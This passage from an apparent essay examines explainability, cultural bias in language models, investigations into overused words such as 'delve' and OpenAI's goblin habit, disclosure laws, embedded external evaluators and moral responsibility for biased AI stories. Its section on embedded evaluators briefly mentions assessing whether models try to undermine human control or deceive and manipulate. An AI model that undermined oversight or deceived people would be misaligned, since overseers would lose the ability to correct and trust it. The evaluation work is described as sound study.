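Suppose the employer interviews everyone with at least 40 points. An applicant with three years of experience and the certificate has 35, and can see that one more year would be enough. If the formula also deducted 10 points for certain postcodes, the applicant could see that too and object. The formula could still be unfair, for example by ignoring experience abroad, but nobody would have to guess how it worked.

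Rudin would also put the burden of proof on whoever uses the opaque model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the proposal as a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. According to the paper, this would probably rule out opaque models for such decisions almost entirely.

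An obvious objection is that Rudin's argument doesn't carry over to large language models. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where the output is typically a score or a category. No points system can read a cover letter or answer an arbitrary question, so there is no interpretable model of similar ability to replace them.

I think the reply is right about chatbots and much weaker about hiring.

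The employer doesn't need a language model to decide whom to interview. The model could extract the years of experience and the certificate from each application, and leave the decision to the points system. Bias could still enter during extraction, for instance if the model failed to recognise a foreign employer or qualification. But the applicant could check the extracted facts and point out that the record shows three years of experience instead of five, which is much easier than disputing a paragraph of plausible reasoning. This approach might be less accurate, and under Rudin's rule the employer would have to show by how much.

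### Whose idea of a good explanation

Even an accurate explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it, and researchers have mostly tested this with Western participants. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed over 200 studies in which people used or judged explanations from AI systems. Most of the studies sampled only Western populations and ignored relevant cultural differences, but still drew conclusions about people in general.

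People don't all want the same kind of explanation. Peters and Carman cite psychological research that found significant differences between how people explain things in many Western, individualist countries and in non-Western, often collectivist ones. A list of feature scores presents a rejection as the sum of one person's attributes. An applicant who thinks more in terms of circumstances might want to know how many people applied, what the team needed or who else was under consideration, but LIME and SHAP score only the model's inputs.

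It is unclear how much this affects real applicants, because the studies that would measure it are missing. A company that sells screening software in Jakarta and Lagos could run them fairly cheaply by giving rejected applicants there different kinds of explanation and testing whether they can tell what would have changed the decision.

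## What can a developer find out that an outsider cannot?

Most methods for explaining a model need its weights, its training text or both, and the developers of most commercial models keep at least the text private. Two investigations of overused words illustrate how much this access matters. Two academics tried to find out why ChatGPT wrote "delve" so often, and OpenAI tried to find out why its own models kept mentioning goblins. Both words are harmless, but the habits arose unintentionally, as cultural patterns in models usually do. The overuse of "delve" may itself be a cultural pattern, if it reflects the English of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

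### "Delve", investigated from outside

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) analysed 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. They picked out 50 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 real abstracts and write new ones from the summaries. The model used 21 of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", significantly more often than the human authors had.

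The overuse could have come from the pretraining text, the example answers, the model's design, algorithms such as the tokeniser, the request for scientific prose, or people's ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to check these directly, so Juzek and Ward looked for substitutes.

"Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?" counted the 21 words in Wikipedia, a collection of mostly news and a large set of scientific preprints, as substitutes for the pretraining text. ChatGPT used the words far more often than any of these sources, so it was probably not just repeating patterns in its training text. The paper also searched a collection of national varieties of English to test a popular theory that raters in countries like Nigeria liked "delve" because people there use it more. The search found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common.

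This is weak evidence against the theory, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In the medical abstracts of 2020, "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words. If it is about as rare in other writing, a million-word sample would contain it once or not at all, which is too few to tell whether Nigerians use it twice as often as Britons.

To test the model's design, they needed two versions of one model that differed only in training. OpenAI offered nothing suitable, so they used Meta's Llama 2 and measured how unpredictable each text was to the base model and to the chat model:

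| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones for the base model, but clearly more predictable for the chat model. Both models have the same design, so this difference probably comes from post-training. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words, and any of these could have caused the difference in predictability.

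Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the training data, the design or the algorithms were causes. They did not rule them out, and still suspect that some play a part.

### What human raters prefer

Juzek and Ward then tested the remaining explanation, the ratings. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with some of the 21 words and one without, and asked which they preferred. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). They were most put off by abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. ChatGPT had also been instructed to use particular words when writing the abstracts, which can make any text worse.

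For a second attempt, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point. The post-trained version wrote "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times. Each word received a score based on this difference:

score of a word = percentage increase from base to post-trained model / 1,000

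"Underscore" increased by 2,829%, so it scores about 2.83. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The researchers had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained "delve" or other notorious words. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored much higher than the other (7.2 against 1.7 on average).

The 400 participants came from the Global South because technology companies often recruit raters there. Of these participants, 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After the researchers removed careless and incomplete responses, 4,039 ratings remained, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

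Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an average of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, which they take as confirmation. That z-score compares 0.524 with zero, though, when the value for no preference is 0.5. Their own figures allow the right comparison:

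standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158
z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

This corresponds to p ≈ 0.13, so chance could plausibly explain the result. The researchers also did not train a model on the ratings, which would have tested whether such a slight preference can make a word many times more frequent. I still think human ratings are the most likely cause, mainly because the base and post-trained models differ so much, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

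Even a clear preference would not have shown why raters have it. The cause might be their age, country or dialect. It might also be the task, since people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may take a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality. The experiment could not separate these explanations because all the participants came from the Global South and did the same task.

An outsider could separate the effects of raters' country and time pressure by recruiting people in Kenya and Britain, for example, and giving only half of each group plenty of time. This would show how such people rate abstracts, but not who rated ChatGPT's answers, what instructions they had or how fast they had to work. OpenAI has not published that information. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because hiring raters in more countries would do little about a habit that comes from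 rushing them.

### The goblins, investigated from inside

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of the same type of habit by people who had the training records. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

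With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the difference in frequency:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34
ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

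Responses from OpenAI's Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This doesn't show that training was responsible, because people who chose the personality may have talked more about fantasy games. The personality also came with written instructions to be playful, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation.

The next step avoided both problems. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs for the same task, and the training software scores them. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher, so OpenAI had unintentionally been training its model to mention the creatures.

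This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the ones elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often creatures appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if goblins tripled from 2% to 6% of outputs with the instructions, they might also triple from 0.1% to 0.3% without them.

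Finally, OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified. Earlier models had written some of the examples, which suggests how the habit spread. A reward makes a word more frequent, some of the resulting outputs become training examples, and training on them makes the word even more frequent, including where the reward never applied.

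OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" this transfer, and that caution is justified because the post does not compare two otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward, which would have been the decisive test. The post also doesn't say how much higher the creature outputs scored. Still, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task using the actual reward scores from training, so its evidence is much stronger than any Juzek and Ward could gather for "delve".

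Most of the records behind it have no public equivalent:

| Record OpenAI used | Closest substitute for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Answers to real users, by date and personality | Answers to the outsider's own prompts |
| Several outputs for the same training task | None |
| The score each reward gave to those outputs | None |
| Outputs from different points in training | Outputs of released models only |
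| GPT-5.5's example answers | None |

An outsider could have traced the goblins to the Nerdy personality fairly quickly by switching between personalities and counting mentions. They would probably have wrongly blamed its playful instructions, which looked like a sufficient cause, and the goblins in ordinary conversations would have remained unexplained. With an open model like Olmo 3, anyone could at least search the post-training data, with OLMoTrace or a simple word count.

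Even with full access, OpenAI did not find the cause quickly. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was known. That model mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI resorted to for Codex, its programming tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", unless they are clearly relevant.

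The company was also lucky that an employee noticed an odd word and asked colleagues to count it. Goblins are easy to notice, but if a model gave Yemeni characters worse jobs than other characters, the pattern might bother nobody at the company, and the records that could explain it would go unused.

### Working with a stand-in model

Outsiders can have partial access to a model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several levels of access, depending on what the developer reveals. With full access, an outsider has the trained model and all its settings. With partial access, the outsider may know the general architecture (the type of network), be able to send the model queries, or both. With no access, the outsider can do neither, as with a bank's internal risk system.

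Their solution is to train a stand-in model on the same data and apply an attribution method to that. To check the results, they retrained the real model on 50 random parts of the training data and recorded how its outputs changed. They then added up the attribution scores of the examples in each part and compared the two rankings:

accuracy = rank correlation between the summed scores and the real model's outputs

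The results for images and text were:

| Real model | Stand-in | Size relative to real model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same architecture | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | Very small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

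Stand-in models with a closely matching architecture did nearly as well as an exact copy, even when they were much smaller, but those with a different architecture did badly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an outsider who knows the architecture can guess the remaining settings, but that attribution is infeasible without knowing the architecture.

The table qualifies both halves of that conclusion. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9 and still failed, so knowing the family may not be enough. Only the image experiment included clearly mismatched architectures. All the text stand-ins were versions of GPT-2, so the study doesn't show how much a wrong guess would matter for language models. Nearly all language models use some form of the transformer architecture, so a reasonable guess may be easier for them than for image models. But even an exact copy of GPT-2 reached only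 0.17, which would be weak evidence in a dispute.

Being able to query the real model hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues trained stand-in models to imitate its outputs. The stand-ins did so successfully, but their attribution scores were no better (for GPT-2, 0.167 with this training and 0.169 without it). Two models can give similar answers and still respond differently to a training example. This is discouraging for outsiders, because queries are usually the only access a company sells.

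The approach also assumes that the outsider has the training data. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing laws that require more transparency about data, but acknowledge that lacking the data would be a more serious obstacle than lacking the model. Missing data was the main obstacle for Juzek and Ward. In the goblin case, even the data would not have been enough, because the habit started with a reward, which a ranking of training documents would not include.

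### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the types of content, and the web domains that supplied the most text (for large companies, the top 10% by volume). They also state whether they used data from their users or text generated by other models.

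California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and approximate size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data.

With a list of the main web domains, Juzek and Ward could have counted "delve" on sites that OpenAI used instead of guessing that Wikipedia and news would be similar, which would have made their negative result about the training text firmer. But neither law requires the developer to say where its raters live or what it told them to look for, so their remaining question would have stayed open.

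The summaries would have been almost useless for explaining the goblins, and legislators did not write these laws for that purpose. The summaries cover datasets, so they would have left out the reward. A statement that some training examples came from earlier models would not have revealed what those examples contained.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is voluntary, but its questions are better. In the December 2025 edition, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on 20 points about training data, mainly for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It did not disclose what instructions it gives the people who produce data, where they work, what they earn, or the sources and purpose of its synthetic data.

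If OpenAI had answered the questions about workers, Juzek and Ward could have recruited people from the right countries and given them similar instructions instead of guessing. One question in the index is which countries have at least 25% of the workers on a data source, and the example of a good answer includes Kenya and a monthly wage. However, a developer can also earn the point by stating that it does not know its workers' conditions, so a high score does not guarantee a useful answer.

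None of those 20 points would have exposed the goblin reward. The closest question is why a developer generates synthetic data, and "to train later models" would be an acceptable answer. People who write the same general questions for every developer cannot anticipate which detail will matter in a particular case.

### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator working inside the company can ask about that detail once it comes up. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Syzov's Ukrainian news report (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details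 of its models' architecture.

A team with such access could probably have traced the goblins if they had appeared in Anthropic's models. It could compare training outputs and, just as usefully, ask the engineers which rewards they had recently added. It could also ask who the raters were. But METR is there to assess risks from advanced AI, and any time it spent on an overused word or a stereotype about Koreans would be taken from that work.

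The public also learns only part of what an assessment finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

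OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to the model at various points in training and to the outputs it produced during training. OpenAI used much the same records to find the goblin reward.

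The other assignments are further from what a search for goblins would need:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire studies the internals of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

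None of these assignments covers cultural patterns or the people who rate answers. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining, so it might be able to trace any odd habit it found there. Answering the question about "delve" would require old rating records, which nobody has asked to see.

The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on each request for further access, may ask for redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce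 will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Under the ban on publishing results about internal models, an evaluator who found a habit like GPT-5.5's before release could have told the company but not the public. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such remarks were among the first clues in the goblin investigation.

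### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of these records. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious users, and that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. A company that spends heavily to find a good mixture of training data loses much of the benefit if competitors can copy it immediately.

Privacy is an even better reason to withhold data in the goblin case. OpenAI counted words in people's conversations with ChatGPT, and many of those conversations must have contained things the users would not want strangers to read. Training text collected from the web also contains personal information, and publishing it in one file would make that information easier to find.

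Copyright gives developers both a respectable and a self-serving reason to withhold training data. Releasing a collection that includes other people's books might infringe their rights, but publishing a list of the titles would not, so a developer that withholds the list may mainly want to avoid being sued. Juzek and Ward suspect that companies keep details about ratings secret partly to avoid scrutiny of raters' working conditions, and they cite reports of low pay and stress.

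These reasons apply to some records much more than others. The number of raters in each country is not personal information and raises no copyright problem, and a competitor would learn little from it. Detailed rating instructions are more valuable because they describe what the developer wants its model to do, but an outside evaluator could read them in confidence.

OpenAI's post also shows that a developer can explain a habit without releasing the underlying records. The post gives percentages, the direction of a reward's effect and part of an instruction, but no private conversations or training data. Readers therefore have to trust the company's account, which is easier when the subject is as harmless as goblins. A company that found a reward favouring stereotypes would have much less reason to write about it, and if it didn't, nobody outside would know that the analysis existed. An embedded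 evaluator could help by checking the published figures against the records and reporting whether they match.

OpenAI could do the same for "delve". It could compare how raters in different countries, and raters who spent more or less time on each answer, responded to the overused words, and publish only the percentages. If OpenAI kept the ratings and recorded how long each one took, this would do much to distinguish the effect of the raters' background from the effect of the rating task.

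## Who is morally responsible for a pattern nobody chose?

Nobody at OpenAI decided that its models should mention goblins, but a reward the company designed encouraged them to. Few people care who was to blame for this, but more would care if the same kind of accident demeaned someone.

Suppose a company sells primary schools an app that writes stories. A teacher enters a child's name and a country, and the app sends the request to a commercial language model. The French families in the stories run bakeries, live on farms or argue about holidays. Every Nigerian family lives in one room without electricity and cannot afford schoolbooks. Many real families in Nigeria are poor, so each story is plausible on its own. But the pattern is a cultural bias if the stories are supposed to reflect the variety of families in a country. It does representational harm to a girl whose grandparents are pharmacists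 in Lagos.

Nobody told the model to portray Nigerians as poor. Its developer knew from published research that language models stereotype nationalities, but had never tested the model's stories about families.

### The argument from lack of control

The best-known reason to think that nobody is to blame comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In simplified form, the argument is:

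1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore, they are not responsible for what it does in that situation.

If the machine cannot bear responsibility either, nobody does, and there is a responsibility gap. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times would fall overall, but it could not have predicted this wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for it.

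The second premise fits the lift better than the story app. The lift keeps learning after installation, while the weights of a commercial language model usually stay the same until the next version. Matthias accepts that people can learn about a trained network by testing it with inputs, but thinks this fails when the network keeps changing. The developer of the story model can therefore test the same weights that the schools will use.

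In a footnote, Matthias argues that being able to predict errors statistically does not help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost optimally doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. His argument is reasonable for one missed meeting but not for a cultural pattern, where the harm is itself statistical. One story about a poor Nigerian family is unobjectionable. The harm comes from all the stories being like this, which a developer can measure without predicting any single sentence.

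Another footnote concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. This is a large concession, because most people who complained about the app would be objecting to its sale to schools without a test or a warning, and hardly anyone would expect the developer to have foreseen a particular story.

### The argument from many hands

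The developer could also point out that many other people contributed to the pattern. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The other three were that developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for the harm it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies all four to machine learning.

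As an excuse, the argument from many hands goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if it would not have happened without them.
2. The stories would have been much the same without any one contributor.
3. Therefore, no contributor is responsible for them.

The second premise is very plausibly true of the people who wrote the training text, since removing one sentence among millions changes almost nothing. It may even be true of the developer, if the app company would otherwise have rented a rival's model with the same bias.

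Thompson, who described the problem to defend personal responsibility, rejects the first premise. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he points out that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses that other person too, and so on until there is nobody left to hold responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it had no other act been enough to bring the outcome about. If no rival had offered a model, the app would have needed this developer's, so the developer can't escape responsibility by pointing to its rivals.

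Thompson blames people for an outcome they caused only if they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance, though deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. This excuses the web authors, who had no way of knowing about the app.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to find anyone responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who neglected the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, although no individual is responsible for how English-language writing portrays Nigeria, somebody approved a school app without checking how it portrayed families from the countries listed in its menu.

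This doesn't solve the whole problem. Thompson admits that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. A manager who skips a test to meet a deadline commits a fairly small fault, even if a million children then read the stories.

### Foreseeing the type of harm

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, flatly rejects the developer's remaining excuse, that it didn't know. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough, so they must have had reasons, and others can ask what those were. Kroll calls the use of an inadequate system malpractice. We expect doctors to meet a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome either.

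Kroll goes too far in claiming that people can always examine and explain how a system works. Researchers have put considerable effort into studying the internals of language models and still cannot say where most of the models' cultural patterns come from. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because people can look for these patterns in 500 of a model's stories without understanding its weights.

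A more serious difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may never have considered whether it was fit to write for schools. The app company decided that it was, at the latest when it put the app on sale, so Kroll's argument applies more directly to the company.

Neither company foresaw the room without electricity. Thompson would say they can still be responsible, because it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes *of that kind* were probable. This seems right, but much depends on how broadly we define the kind. If it is "some bias or other", every developer has foreseen every bias, and foresight no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. A definition as narrow as "Nigerian families without electricity" would mean that developers hardly ever foresee their mistakes.

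A sensible definition is one that is narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "Stereotyped portrayals of nationalities" suggests generating stories for each country and comparing them. This would have cost very little. Suppose that in a suitably varied collection, half of the Nigerian families would be poor. The probability that 12 independently written stories would *all* show poor families is then:

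(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.02%

One employee could have found the problem in a morning. By contrast, suppose the model gave unhappy endings only to stories about left-handed children from one Nigerian state. A reasonable set of tests could easily miss that, and a developer that had run them would have a good excuse. Some responsibility gaps may therefore remain, but only for patterns that careful people would not have looked for.

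Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks what would be so bad about such a responsibility gap. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is obviously to blame, despite being unable to predict what the vehicle would do. Gaps can therefore arise, if they arise at all, only where nobody was careless or malicious. If careless people remain blameworthy, a gap gives nobody an incentive to be careless.

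Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody needs to worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mostly a dispute about the word "gap". A more practical objection is that Königs's engineer works alone, because Königs deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands. With the story app, outsiders may be unable to find out who was careless, because the companies own the test records and emails. A company that expects to keep its carelessness secret has little reason to fear being blamed, even if it deserves to be.

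#### What else can go missing

Blame is only one of the things at stake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, and all of them could occur at the school:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the stories.
- **Moral accountability:** when the girl asks why her family in the story is so poor, the teacher has no explanation to give her.
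- **Public accountability:** a state school must justify its conduct to the public, but a private company it cannot question controls the software.
- **Active responsibility:** the engineers never thought of the portrayal of Nigerians as part of their job, or lacked the time or motivation to deal with it.

Because this type of harm was foreseeable, the first gap is largely closed, but the other three remain open. Even if the developer deserves blame, the teacher will still have nothing to tell the girl. A contract that entitles the school to answers from the company would help with public accountability, and assigning an engineer to check how the app portrays nationalities would help with active responsibility.

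Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on a single technical or legal fix. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology together with the people and institutions around it, so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and capacities. Their outline is too general to guide what the app company should do next, but they are right to treat the engineers' idea of their own job as part of the problem.

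### Who knew, who could act and who gained

Thompson's examples mostly concern organisations with a hierarchy, where someone at the top can order an inquiry. AI products often have no such person. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains of separate organisations, connected by flows of data, in which each knows little about what happens beyond its immediate partners. The teacher may not know which model the app uses, and the model's developer may not know that schools are using it.

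Asking the same three questions about each contributor gives a clearer picture than asking who caused the stories:

| Contributor | What did it know? | What could it change? | What did it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web authors | Nothing about the app | Their own pages | Nothing from the app |
| Data collectors | That web text covers countries unevenly | Sources and filters | Wages or fees |
| Raters | The answers they saw | Their own ratings | Wages, often low |
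| Developer | That models stereotype nationalities | Training, tests and release | Fees from every app that uses the model |
| App company | That children would read the stories | Choice of model, instructions, tests and sale | Subscriptions |
| School | What the company told it | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Cheap reading material |
| Teacher | The stories used in class | Whether to use a story | Time |

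It would be unreasonable to blame web authors for the pattern. A charity that described a family without electricity to raise money for solar lamps told the truth for a good reason. An author who wrote lies about Nigerians deserves blame for the lies, but could not have known that a school app would one day depend on them.

The raters are nearly as easy to excuse. They may have preferred moving stories about hardship to dull ones about dentists, but they saw one comparison at a time and followed the developer's instructions. The data collectors could see more, since they could count how many of the pages about Nigeria dealt with poverty. If they worked for the developer, the developer could have used that count. If they were a separate non-profit that gathered text for general use, they could at least have published it.

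The developer and the app company bear the most responsibility. The developer didn't know about the schools, and the app company couldn't retrain the model, but these facts excuse little. The developer could have tested how the model portrayed different nationalities without knowing who would use it. The app company could have read a dozen stories for each country on its menu, then added an instruction to vary the families' circumstances. If that failed, it could have removed the feature.

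Gaining from the app affects who should pay for precautions, though it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. The teacher gains by going home ten minutes earlier and doesn't deserve blame for it. A company that earns money from every story can reasonably pay to check a sample of them. It would be unfair for the company to collect the fees and leave the checking to the school, an arrangement close to what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

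The school's share of the responsibility depends on what it asked the company. A head teacher can't audit a language model, but can ask how the company tested the stories and refuse to buy the app if the answer is vague.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

The girl's parents will probably complain to the teacher, who chose the story and handed it out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In the same way, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

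Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a "dynamic and flexible process" that can accommodate new technology. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) helps explain why Tigard and Matthias disagree. Some philosophers hold that a person's knowledge and control determine whether they are responsible, and that blame is correct only if it matches those facts. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another make people responsible. Matthias clearly belongs to the first group, and Tigard's description of responsibility as a flexible process fits the second.

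If practices come first, it's easy to see how they could adapt to AI, but they could also adapt badly. Oimann and Tollon mention the objection that young children would become responsible if most people started to blame them. The usual reply is that blame must also be *fitting*. That condition matters in the teacher's case, because parents may well get used to blaming teachers for what software writes. To explain why this blame would be unfitting, we would probably have to mention how little the teacher knew and could control, which brings us back to Matthias's first premise. Tigard may be right that our practices can cope with AI, but that doesn't guarantee that we will blame the right people.

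The teacher is sometimes at fault, though. A teacher who has handed out one story about Nigeria has no reason to be suspicious, but after ten stories all set in the same dark room, the teacher should have noticed the pattern and told someone.

Many teachers would quietly rewrite the story instead. An article on AIhub argues that Elish's account overlooks this work. People near an automated system continually correct its mistakes, and others then credit the system with the resulting reliability. The teachers' corrections would also hide the problem from the app's company, which may sincerely believe that its stories are fine if it receives no complaints.

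A way for teachers to report bad stories would therefore do more good than telling them to be careful. Medicine has a precedent. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Once the app company receives reports, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem, and if it passes them on to the developer, the developer can't either.

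### Responsibility without blame

Even if both companies had tested everything carefully, the model would still have learned from a body of text in which Nigeria is mostly portrayed as poor. Nobody is to blame for that text as a whole, but it seems that someone still has to do something about it.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young analyzes this kind of situation in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless. The landlords, estate agents and employers she deals with obey the law, and most of them treat her decently. But their actions, combined with those of many others, leave her unable to find a home she can afford. Young calls this structural injustice. She argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the structure shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility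 is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together.

People don't all bear the same share of responsibility. Young suggests considering their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise. By these criteria, the developer's share is large because it decides what its models learn from. Schools have little power individually, but 500 of them would have considerable power if they refused to renew their subscriptions. Charities and newspapers could publish more about Nigerians who are not in trouble, which would be worthwhile even without language models.

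Young's account suits diffuse cultural harm because it doesn't require anyone to trace a story to particular documents. Under it, web authors share the task of addressing the harm without being guilty of it. This avoids the injustice of holding a whole group responsible for harm that only a few members directly caused, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses.

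An uncomfortable consequence is that victims share the task too, because they have the strongest interest in change. Nigerian parents know best what the stories leave out, so the app company should ask them. It should also pay them, since it would otherwise be getting free help to fix a product it sells.

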